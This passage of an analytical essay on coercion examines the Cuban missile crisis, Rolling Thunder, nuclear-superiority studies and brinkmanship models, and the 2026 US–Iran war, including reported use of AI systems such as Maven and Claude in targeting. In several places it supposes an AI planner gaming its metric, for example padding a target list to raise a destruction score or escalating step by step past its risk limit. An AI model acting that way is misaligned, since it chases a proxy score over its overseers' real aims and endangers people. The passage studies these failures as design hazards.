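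The inequality gives a different ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that p was 0.7, q was 0.4, H was 100 and v, the value of the missiles to Khrushchev, was 50. Removing them would spare him 30, so he would refuse. Raising H by 30 percent would increase that to only 39. A non-invasion pledge that cut q to 0.2 would instead increase it to 50, equal to v. If the withdrawal from Turkey then offset 10 of his loss, v would fall to 40 and he would accept. The example leaves out any effect of American nuclear superiority, but it shows how two concessions could succeed where much more pressure would not.

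Replacing the pressure score with "the chance that the missiles leave without a war" would have been a large improvement, though probably not enough. A military planner searches a list of military moves, and that list would not have included withdrawing the Jupiter missiles, which were in Turkey under a NATO decision. The terms also came from Khrushchev, who proposed the pledge on Friday and the Turkish trade on Saturday, so a planner that did not treat the opponent's offers as possible plans would have had to come up with the terms itself. The secrecy of the Jupiter promise mattered only because of its effect on NATO and American politics, which a model of only Washington and Moscow leaves out.

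### Rolling Thunder, 1965–68

From 2 March 1965 to the end of October 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In theory, Hanoi would give way once the harm from continuing the war outweighed the benefit, and the fear of losing what was still intact would affect it more than the damage already done. American planners therefore spared most of the industry around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong at first. President Johnson also feared that a sudden heavy attack would bring in China, as the advance into North Korea had done in 1950.

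Rolling Thunder was only partly an example of gradual pressure. George and Simons treated its first months largely as try-and-see, because Johnson set no deadline and left the demand vague. The Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* describes reprisal raids that grew into sustained bombing "of rising intensity". In mid-March the campaign still consisted of one mission a week in the southern part of North Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. After a month without a response, officials were losing their optimism.

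Johnson and a few advisers approved strike targets, often over lunch on Tuesdays, from lists the military proposed. Over time the raids moved north and expanded from roads, bridges, barracks and depots to the main fuel stores in mid-1966 and to power stations and factories in 1967. Areas around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border remained restricted for much of the campaign.

Johnson also paused the bombing, for several days in May 1965 and for 37 days from Christmas Eve that year, to show Hanoi that restraint would bring relief. But Hanoi could take a pause as a loss of nerve, and it used the time to repair roads and move supplies. George and Simons noted that the administration was addressing several audiences at once and that its demands on Hanoi stayed unclear. Hanoi therefore could not be sure what it had to do to get relief.

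American aircraft flew about 25,000 attack sorties against North Vietnam in 1965, 79,000 in 1966 and 108,000 in 1967, and the annual weight of bombs rose from about 63,000 tons to 226,000. The CIA estimated that the cost to the United States of inflicting each dollar of damage rose from $6.60 in 1965 to $9.60 in 1966.

One reason was that the North adapted. It spread its fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, built bypasses and ferries where bridges had been, evacuated people from the towns, and put hundreds of thousands of people to work on repairs. Soviet and Chinese aid replaced much of what the bombs destroyed and helped to build air defences that, according to the Air Force studies in *Air War Vietnam*, were becoming more effective by 1966. The CIA's *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* found that the raids had made moving men and supplies harder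 and somewhat more expensive, but that the flow to the South had still increased. It found no discernible effect on Hanoi's determination, though it credited the bombing with raising morale in South Vietnam, which was another of its aims.

In a simple model, adaptation can defeat gradual pressure. Each month, a planner adds raids that would do another 20 units of harm. By the next month, the neighbour has found ways to avoid 30 percent of the harm it was suffering. In this example, p is 0.8, q is 0.3 and v is 40.

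| Month | Pressure added so far (the planner's score) | Harm the raids still do (H) | Harm that compliance avoids | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | resists |
| 5 | 100 | 55 | 28 | resists |
| 10 | 200 | 65 | 32 | resists |
| 20 | 400 | 67 | 33 | resists |

The planner's score keeps rising, but H never gets past 67, and the neighbour would comply only above 80. In the model, the neighbour considers only the raids it is suffering now. If it believed the threat of further steps, it would count those too and might give in early. Gradual pressure depends on this belief, and each month that the neighbour copes gives it less reason to fear the next step.

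### The warnings

In September 1964, before the sustained bombing began, the Pentagon tested the idea in a war game called SIGMA II. When the American side escalated its bombing, the players representing Hanoi continued the war. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that senior military, diplomatic and intelligence officials took part, and that the result suggested Johnson faced a situation he could not win. War on the Rocks reports that the director of a SIGMA game that year had also written that the North could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air or commando raid. That judgment was about South Vietnam's forces, which were far weaker than America's.

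A war game like SIGMA II is weak evidence about a foreign government, since Americans played Hanoi and had to guess what it would do. But the administration's expectation that bombing would work was also a guess. The game at least gave the administration a second model of Hanoi that conflicted with its own, which was a reason to look for evidence before bombing.

By the summer of 1966, JASON, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, had assessed the campaign at McNamara's request. They found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its existing level. North Vietnam was a farming country with few worthwhile targets, and its allies supplied most of its weapons. The scientists also saw no firm basis for saying how much bombing would achieve the campaign's aims, or whether any feasible amount would. The designers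 of an AI planner would have needed to know that relationship between force and result, which nobody knew.

Time's *Pentagon Papers* noted that Johnson kept up heavy bombing even after his own experts found that it might be strengthening the North's resolve. If the experts were right, each step raised v along with H.

### Too gradual, or never likely to work

Many American airmen blamed the restrictions. *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), an official history of the campaign's first two years, says in its foreword that the Air Force had never operated with so many restraints and to so little effect. On this view, a heavy blow in 1965 would have shocked Hanoi before it could disperse its fuel or build its defences. The model above allows for that. If the first five months of raids came at once, H would be 100, compliance would spare the neighbour 50, and it would withdraw.

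If v were 60 instead of 40, however, the sudden attack would fail too. This roughly matches the other explanation, that no bombing could have achieved what Johnson wanted. If bombing coerces through denial, as Pape argued from more than thirty air campaigns, Rolling Thunder had little chance of working, because from 1965 to 1968 the communist strategy in the South was mainly guerrilla war, which bombing the North could do little to prevent. McNamara told senators in August 1967 that, apart from food, communist forces in the South needed only about 15 tons of outside supplies a day, which a few trucks could carry. The military history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Pape as finding no evidence that a "sharp knock" in 1965 would have done better than the one in 1967.

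North Vietnam had two years to adapt before the heavy bombing of 1967, so the failure of that bombing does not show what heavy bombing would have done at the start of the campaign.

Supporters of a heavy blow also point to 1972, when President Nixon bombed the North hard in two campaigns, Linebacker I and II, and Hanoi signed an agreement in January 1973. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, compared all three campaigns and found that they differed significantly in their political usefulness and that Rolling Thunder contributed little. He attributed much of the difference to circumstances. In 1972 the North was fighting a conventional war with tanks and artillery, which needed fuel and ammunition, and Nixon was asking for much less than Johnson had. The agreement let Hanoi keep its troops in the South. In terms of the inequality, the 1972 bombing did more than Rolling Thunder to lower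 the North's chance of military success, and Nixon's demand threatened less of what the North valued.

The second explanation fits more of the evidence, including the warnings officials received before and during the campaign. Gradualism probably made the bombing less effective, but in a faster campaign the United States would still have been asking Hanoi to abandon its main national goal.

### What each form requires of a planner

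| Form | What the planner must have | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | A government decision about what happens at the deadline, and a rule for partial compliance | The target calls a bluff, and the coercer has to fight or back down |
| Tacit ultimatum | Preparations that the target will notice and connect with the demand | The target misses the deadline because it never knew there was one |
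| Try-and-see | A way to tell a real response from ordinary activity, and time to wait for it | The target takes the pause between steps for weakness |
| Gradual pressure | An estimate of how fast the target adapts, and a limit on the number of steps | The target adapts while the planner keeps adding force |

Laos and Vietnam show how limited pressure can look like weakness. In 1961 Kennedy hinted early that he would settle for a neutral Laos, and the communist side rejected the American proposal and launched a new offensive. In 1965, according to George and Simons, Hanoi apparently believed that the bombing was meant mainly to improve Washington's position in negotiations. A planner using try-and-see would need to explain its restraint to the target, for example by having a mediator say what a pause is for and how long it will last.

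An ultimatum is the easiest form of coercion to write into an objective, because the demand, deadline and punishment are all explicit. Designers may therefore favor it for reasons unrelated to the target. The deadline also removes the chance to learn that a government is willing to withdraw but needs another week, so someone must be able to extend it without making the threat look empty.

Gradual pressure suits an optimizing planner best and is probably the most dangerous form to give one. The planner gets a new decision every week and a measure that always goes up, and a lack of response counts as a reason to escalate. The obvious safeguard is a ceiling on escalation. For example, after three steps without a concession, the planner would have to stop proposing larger raids and refer the decision to people who can change the demand. The ceiling would have to stay secret, because a target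 that learned of it would know exactly how much it had to endure.

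## Deciding whether nuclear superiority or brinkmanship adds leverage

The coercer in the valley can threaten strikes because it would survive carrying them out. If both sides had nuclear weapons, a threat to destroy the neighbour's cities would be hard to believe, since the coercer would probably lose its own. H would be enormous, but p would be close to zero. Strategists have proposed two ways for a nuclear state to get leverage anyway. It can build a larger arsenal than its adversary's, so that it would lose less in a war, or it can use brinkmanship, pressing the adversary by raising a shared risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls.

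### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling set out the logic of brinkmanship in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A leader who would never choose nuclear war may still do something that could lead to it, such as ordering a blockade or putting bombers on alert. Once hostile forces are close together and nervous, a pilot may stray across a border or an officer may fire without orders. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It can work as long as the target believes that war might start without either side choosing it.

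Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, not as the edge of a cliff. If two climbers are roped together on it, both may fall if either slips. One can frighten the other into giving way by moving further down the slope, even though neither would ever jump.

A small risk of nuclear war can be enough to coerce because the war would be so harmful. Suppose it would do the neighbour 5,000 units of harm, while the valley is worth 40 to it. If refusing raises the chance of war by one percentage point, it adds 50 to the harm the neighbour expects, so the neighbour withdraws. But the coercer runs the same risk. If war would harm it as much, it should take that risk only if it values the withdrawal at more than 50.

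As with any other threat, the danger also has to shrink when the target complies, or p and q rise together.

### Powell's model

In the late 1980s, the political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. In a simplified version, two states take turns, and each can either give in, which ends the crisis, or escalate, which raises the risk of disaster. After each escalation, chance determines whether the disaster happens. The crisis resembles an auction in which the states bid with risk instead of money.

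How high a state will bid depends on how much it wants the stake and how bad the disaster would be. Let S be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a disaster, and count giving in as zero. A state that is sure to win if it survives should accept a total risk r as long as

(1 − r) × S > r × D

The highest acceptable risk is therefore S / (S + D). The stake in this table is always worth 10.

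| Score for disaster | Highest total risk accepted | Steps of 2% that fit within it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 33% | 20 |
| −200 | 4.8% | 2 |
| −2,000 | 0.5% | none |

No weapons test or study of past wars can determine which row is right, because the score compares the loss of cities with a gain in one dispute. A designer who chose minus 20 because it seemed large enough compared with 10 would build a planner that accepts a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

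Even a planner with the more cautious score of minus 200 can accept far more risk than its limit allows if it decides one step at a time. Ten steps with a 2 percent risk each add up to a risk of 18 percent. A planner that considered all ten in advance would reject them, since the plan would be worth about minus 28 even if it were certain to win at the end. But a planner that decides step by step weighs only the next 2 percent risk, because the risks it has already survived no longer count. Each step looks worthwhile if the planner thinks it has more than a 41 percent chance of making the adversary quit, so a planner that is slightly too optimistic every time will take all ten.

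In Powell's model, crises become dangerous because neither state knows how far the other will go. If both knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would give in at once. The less determined state can even win if its opponent overestimates its resolve and quits first.

### Kroenig against Sechser and Fuhrmann

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, added the size of arsenals to this theory. He argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it would accept more risk. If superiority cut the loss from 200 to 150, for example, the highest risk the state would accept would rise from 4.8 to 6.3 percent. This effect is real, but caring more about the stake can easily outweigh it. An inferior state that cared twice as much would accept a risk of 9.1 percent.

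Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. A state won if it achieved its basic goals. States with the larger arsenal won 14 of 26 times (54 percent), and states with the smaller one won 4 of 26 times (15 percent). The relationship held after he controlled for conventional strength and for selection into crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, makes the stronger claim that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their goals. The raw rates differ only by a factor of three and a half, so the rest of that figure depends on the statistical model.

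In the same journal issue, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". It argued that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could punish the target with few consequences for itself. Although nuclear weapons can destroy territory, they can't be used to occupy it, and the user would face severe consequences. Nuclear states have also seldom combined a compellent demand with an explicit nuclear threat, as *Standoffs* notes, so any advantage would have to come mostly from the target's knowledge that the weapons exist.

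Their evidence was Sechser's collection of 210 compellent threats. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that nuclear states succeeded 10 times (20 percent), while other states succeeded 32 percent of the time. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 percent of the time. These rates are all below the 41.4 percent Sechser found for the same threats, because the two researchers didn't count a concession as a success if the challenger had to fight for it.

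| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Crises between nuclear-armed states, 1945–2001 | Compellent threats by any state, 1918–2001 |
| Unit | One side of a pair of opponents (52) | One threat (210) |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear challengers against non-nuclear ones |
| Success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to the threat |
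| Raw rates | 54% against 15% | 20% against 32% |

Both findings can be true. A larger arsenal might help in a contest between two nuclear powers even if nuclear weapons do nothing to make a country like North Vietnam change its policy.

Kroenig debated Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog Duck of Minerva in early 2013. He objected that their study consisted mostly of threats to non-nuclear states, so little could be learned from it about crises between nuclear powers. Their central objection to his data was that a state can win a crisis without coercing anyone. His 20 crises include Able Archer, for instance, in which nobody demanded anything. In his final reply, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig stressed his theoretical contribution, an explanation of why superiority should lead to victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) kept to their conclusion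 in *Nuclear Weapons Are (Still) Poor Instruments of Blackmail*.

Kroenig is right that the 210 threats are a poor test of superiority between nuclear powers, but his own sample is so small that a few coding judgements could affect the result. If no pair of opponents had two winners, the superior side won 14 of 18 decided contests. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 times in 100. If a historian gave two of those wins to the other side, the split would be 12 to 6, and the probability would rise to about a quarter. This crude check ignores Kroenig's control variables, but historians do dispute such codings. Francis Gavin, for example, objected that the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962 were closely connected, and a dataset that lists them separately counts them as independent evidence.

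Sechser and Fuhrmann's raw success rates also have limits. Nuclear states made only about 50 of the threats, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. The comparison makes a large nuclear advantage unlikely but does not show that nuclear weapons are a handicap. It also doesn't account for the size of the demands. If nuclear states tend to demand more than other states, such as a province rather than a border post, equal success rates would hide a considerable advantage.

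### What later studies add

Reviewers of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book raised two further problems. In *Roundtable XI-15*, from the scholarly review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Kyle Beardsley questioned which state to label the "challenger", using Cuba as his example. Khrushchev's retreat is a compellent success if Washington was the challenger because it demanded the removal of the missiles, but if Moscow was the challenger because it sent them, the United States was defending the status quo. Dropping one success would lower the nuclear states' success rate only from 20 to about 18 percent, so the label matters more for understanding Cuba than for the average. The second problem is that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. They may therefore face more stubborn opponents, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are.

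*Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, responds to Kroenig with a different measure of nuclear strength, whether a state's weapons could survive an attack. This matters because a state with 200 missiles safely at sea can destroy its opponent's cities even if the opponent has 2,000.

Fanlo and Sukin's *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority* (2023) accepts that superiority is associated with victory, but finds that the association weakens as the gap between the arsenals grows. Their explanation is that a vastly inferior state risks annihilation, so it will concede before a crisis starts unless conceding also threatens its existence. The inferior states that do enter a crisis are therefore the ones prepared to take great risks. In Powell's terms, a weak state with a possible loss of 200 stays out of the crisis if its stake is 10, but if its stake is 60 it accepts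 a risk of up to 23 percent, far above the 6.3 percent that its better-armed opponent accepts.

Downes and Glaser (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps had not properly accounted for such choices. They separated crises that the target could have avoided from threats that took it by surprise. When both sides choose to enter a crisis, each already knows about the other's weapons, so the outcome depends on the signals they send once it has begun. When the target could not opt out, the arsenals should affect the outcome. One of their case studies is Japan in 1945, which could not have taken the atomic bomb into account when it went to war in 1941. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

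A planner can apply their distinction by checking whether the neighbour knew that the coercer had nuclear weapons when it sent its brigade into the valley. If it did, it had already decided that they were not a sufficient reason to stay out, and adding a bonus for the arsenal to every forecast would count the same weapons twice.

Superiority could also help by preventing challenges, and prevented challenges would never appear in data on how crises end. But *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examined who starts crises, and its findings also counted against the view that the nuclear balance matters. Nuclear rivals may compete in other ways instead. A study by Kyle Atwell and David Logan found that two states with nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly, according to Lewis's (2026) summary in *Credible Threats*, a digest of new research.

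*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting results to differences between crises. Some give one side a reason to strike first, and some are much easier for leaders to control than others, so a study's findings depend on which crises it includes. On the present evidence, a planner should give warhead counts little weight in a crisis that both sides chose to enter. It might give them more weight when a threat comes as a surprise, though few cases support even that.

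### What superiority did in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had, by most counts, around ten times as many long-range nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Kroenig sees Khrushchev's retreat as what theory predicts, because the side with more to lose gave way.

Some evidence from the time supports him. On 16 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the ExCom that CIA director John McCone thought Khrushchev feared American nuclear weapons more than Americans feared his. The United States then put its bombers on an exceptionally high alert, while the Soviet Union avoided a comparable step. Trachtenberg, who studied the American records, found little sign that superiority had made Kennedy's advisers bolder, but he thought the Soviets were probably cautious because they knew they were weaker.

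In 1982 six of Kennedy's advisers, including Rusk and McNamara, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the Cuban missile crisis, because nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides. They gave more credit to American conventional strength around Cuba. They wrote this during an argument over President Reagan's nuclear build-up, which gave them a reason to play superiority down. But McNamara had said something similar on the first day of the crisis, when he told his colleagues that the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, though the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially.

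The United States also had nuclear superiority during the 1961 Berlin crisis, but the Soviet Union had stronger local forces, and the Berlin Wall stayed up. That supports conventional strength as the explanation for the outcome in Cuba. The evidence from Berlin is mixed, though, because Khrushchev also failed to get the Western powers out of the city.

A third interpretation is that the danger both sides shared mattered more than the difference between their arsenals. Local Soviet commanders shot down the U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's approval, the kind of event Schelling had in mind. The Americans did not know that the submarines their navy was harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy was therefore using the shared danger as leverage without knowing how great it was.

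Fear of losing control probably explains the haste of the final weekend of the Cuban crisis better than nuclear superiority does, since the arsenals were the same on Saturday as on Monday. Superiority may still have made Khrushchev more afraid. The United States had nuclear superiority, had stronger local forces, and made concessions, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

The estimates of the risk are just as hard to use. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy said the odds of war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as 1 in 100. A designer might try to infer from these figures how bad Kennedy thought a disaster would be. If the stake was 10, knowingly accepting a one-in-three risk would imply a loss of no more than 20,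 while accepting a 1-in-100 risk would allow a loss of up to 990.

### Creating a danger that the planner does not control

Brinkmanship suits an AI planner poorly because the planner is designed to find actions with predictable results. If its simulator moves units only when they are ordered to move, accidents never happen in the simulation and a nuclear alert looks perfectly safe. If the planner's model also predicts that alerts will frighten the adversary, the planner would recommend them freely, because they seem to win concessions at no risk.

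The designers could add a chance of disaster, but they would have to guess its size. None of Kroenig's 20 crises led to nuclear war. If the crises were independent, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result even with an average risk of 14 percent per crisis. The record therefore can't show whether the risk in a typical crisis is above or below the 4.8 percent limit.

Once the simulator includes disasters, the planner will look for actions that frighten the neighbour without creating much real danger. Most people would want this, but it is a form of bluffing, and it stops working if the neighbour learns that the coercer's alerts are safe. To restore the fear, the planner would have to make accidents more likely, for example by giving local commanders more freedom to fire. Nuclear forces have safeguards and chains of command to prevent such accidents.

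Automating the launch decision does not remove this difficulty. A trigger that fires only when the target crosses a line is an ordinary threat with a very high p. It leaves something to chance only if it can malfunction, and then it also endangers a target that complies. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, points out that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system during the Cold War. But Moscow kept it secret, so it could not have frightened the West into concessions.

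### Whether a machine would be steadier than a leader

Software could still reduce some of the dangers of a crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union, and both sides sent up fighters. Nobody had thought to cancel the flight. A system that tracked every patrol, exercise and alert could have warned Kennedy about the flight beforehand. It could also add up the risks that leaders accept one at a time, and remind an exhausted president late in a crisis of the limit he set at the start.

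Leaders are not reliably cautious either. During the same weekend, Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba.

But a steady planner can still exceed its risk limit if its estimates are wrong. Suppose it limits total risk to 4.8 percent and estimates that each step carries a risk of 0.5 percent, when the true figure is 2 percent. It will take nine steps, at a calculated total risk of 4.4 percent and an actual risk of 16.6 percent. It will do the same in every crisis, and a rival that works out the limit can hold out until the planner reaches it.

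Leaders can also change their minds about what a disaster would mean as it comes closer. Kennedy may have done so when he held back the planned retaliation for the U-2 lost over Cuba. An AI planner would have kept using the value its designers set for disaster before the crisis. The case for using a machine is therefore much stronger for finding unintended dangers than for deciding how much danger to create. The flight near the North Pole was an unintended danger, and cancelling it would not have required anyone to put a value on nuclear war.

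## Measuring progress during a campaign: the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, within a day. The main American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, ended in a ceasefire after 38 days, but the United States and Iran still had no settlement in early December. With help from AI systems, American commanders could count what their forces hit, often within minutes, but they had much less evidence of whether Iran's leaders were closer to giving in.

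### What the United States wanted

In a statement quoted in the White House's *Peace Through Strength*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said President Trump had ordered the military to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry, so that Iran could not rebuild the ability to project power abroad. Caine said his forces had achieved all three objectives.

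Other aims came and went during the war. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), in FDD's Long War Journal, lists ending Iran's support for allied armed groups, making sure the country never acquires a nuclear weapon, giving Iranians a chance to take over their government and, from 6 March, "unconditional surrender". It calls these aims inconsistent and at times conflicting. Regime change and surrender conflict most clearly, because a government that expects its enemies to overthrow it anyway puts q close to p.

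| Aim | Could force achieve it without Iran's consent? | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the navy | Yes | The largest ships were gone by April, but half of the Revolutionary Guards' small attack boats survived |
| Destroy missiles and drones | Yes, in principle | Many survived, and Iran was still using both in July |
| Destroy the defence industry | Yes, until Iran rebuilds it | American forces had attacked 90 percent of weapons factories by April |
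| Prevent a nuclear weapon | In part | Iran still had its highly enriched uranium at the ceasefire |
| End support for armed groups | No | No evidence by July that Iran had stopped |
| Change the regime | Force can kill leaders, but Iranians would have to replace the system | Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him |
| Obtain surrender | No | Iran refused |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | In part, by escorting ships | Iran was still attacking ships in December |

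The last aim arose from the war itself. About a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through the strait before the war, and Iran then restricted traffic there to pressure its enemies.

Caine's objectives also depend on Iran's decisions. After bombs destroy a missile factory, Iran can build another unless the United States keeps bombing or gets Iran to accept limits and inspections. A planner that recorded a lasting success as soon as the factory was destroyed would do so too early.

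### What the official totals leave out

The White House counted over 10,200 sorties and over 13,000 strike targets. The targets included more than 2,000 command and control targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 industrial targets and 450 ballistic missile targets. With the drone, naval and mine targets also listed, these total about 7,500, which leaves more than 5,000 strike targets unaccounted for in the published breakdown.

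Most of these figures measure what American forces did. Judging the three military objectives also requires knowing what Iran had left, which FDD's Long War Journal found much less clear. Reports citing American and Israeli officials suggested that between a third and more than half of Iran's missiles could have survived, along with 20 to 50 percent of its launchers and up to half of its drones. Caine's totals did not separate destroyed missile sites from those only damaged or buried, and Iran had reportedly begun digging out its underground bunkers before the ceasefire.

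Even an accurate percentage can mislead. Caine said American forces had destroyed over 95 percent of Iran's naval mines. If Iran started with about 5,000, as American intelligence estimated in 2019, more than 200 could remain. The White House's figure of 97 percent would leave about 150. Either number is enough to worry shipowners, whose fear doesn't fall in proportion to the number of mines.

Iran's behaviour was sometimes more informative than the count of targets destroyed. American forces said they had destroyed more than 2,000 command and control nodes, but on 7 April Iran struck a Saudi petrochemical complex at Jubail and called it a response to strikes on its own petrochemical plants the day before. Someone in Iran could still find out what had been hit, choose a matching target and get the order through.

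The count also could not rise much further without new targets. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told Washington that the list of strike targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The planner in the earlier example of Goodhart's law, which is rewarded for destroying targets, would add less important ones to the list. A commander trying to coerce Iran should instead ask why it was still fighting after losing most of the targets on it.

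### What AI did, and what remains inference

US officials have confirmed that AI helped run the air campaign. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that the operation used the Maven Smart System to conduct its strike missions, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data in one display. A Pentagon spokesperson said classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next and peak daily use of generative AI reached about 20 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. These figures measure how heavily people used the system, not how much it improved their decisions.

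According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said in March that AI tools were sifting data for his commanders and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name the tools.

The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is weaker. The most detailed claims come from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. According to Anews' summary of their account, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of strike targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source described a smaller role for Claude, mainly finding and summarizing intelligence, and said that people still ran the targeting process.

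Later articles can make this evidence look stronger than it is. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states as fact that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours, but it cites the Post for this claim. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* is more careful and attributes Claude's role to "reporting". The military likely used Claude in the campaign, but it is not publicly established whether Claude proposed particular strike targets or mostly summarized documents for people who did.

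IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon credited Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, with a role in strikes over 96 hours. But in March CBS News described Claude as the only large AI model that had so far operated on the Pentagon's classified systems. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing when the military used Grok and for what.

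The bombing of a girls' school in Minab on the first day killed more than 150 people, and AI's part in it is also unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the most likely cause was a failure to update intelligence maps. A running total of strike targets would count that attack the same as a hit on a missile depot.

None of this evidence suggests that AI chose the aims of the war. Caine attributed the objectives to the president's order. Maven can generate "courses of action", but Klare describes these as covering attack routes, munitions and which unit should strike. Planning a strike is a much narrower task than planning how to make a government change its policy.

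Klare also reports that the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce a new list of strike targets within minutes. This feedback covers only damage. Over 38 days, a planner could have received a damage total every day but seen Iran make one major decision, to accept the ceasefire. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused the two.

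The war also exposed a gap in the data about American forces. In September, Stanley said the department needed a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of its munitions (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A coercer has to know how long it can keep up the pressure, because the target will be trying to work that out too.

### What Iran decided

The White House presented the ceasefire of early April as Iran's capitulation. It said Iran had agreed to reopen the strait, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran had "begged" for the ceasefire. But two days later, Iran was still restricting shipping and both governments were claiming victory. Talks in Islamabad failed to produce a settlement, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports to cut off its oil revenue.

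In June the two sides reached a memorandum of understanding, but it soon collapsed because they disagreed about the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). A planner that scored agreements when they were announced would have recorded two successes by now.

The bombing resumed in July. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) cites Iranian authorities as saying that American forces had attacked 95 locations in 12 cities over ten days. Iran struck countries that host American bases, including Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. By 27 July the two governments were talking again. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Oman and Qatar were looking for a compromise, but that Iran still insisted that ships use a route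 under its control.

In August the two sides disagreed even about what they were negotiating. Washington wanted a broad deal, while Tehran said the Strait of Hormuz was the only issue, according to Al-Monitor's *Why Iran is fighting to keep Hormuz at center of US negotiations* (2026). By the end of the month Trump had rejected a return to the earlier deal on the strait and was looking to economic pressure instead, as Hilotin reported in *Trump shuts the door on Iran deal*.

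The economic campaign threatened sanctions against countries and banks that did business with Iran. *Dire Strait* (Azizi, 2026) described an Iranian economy already in serious trouble, with food prices in July 128 percent higher than a year earlier. The United Arab Emirates suspended trade with Iran, but China, which buys around 80 percent of Iran's seaborne crude, promised to protect its interests. Iran's leaders dismissed the threat. The supreme leader had already put a hardliner, Ahmad Vahidi, in charge of the Revolutionary Guards on 10 August and told him to prepare for offensive operations. On 22 August Mohsen Rezaei, the new secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran could attack American economic interests if the campaign intensified.

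Negotiators nevertheless met in New York in September. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that they were exploring a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. They had not reached one by early December. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form," according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Three days later Rezaei replied that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions.

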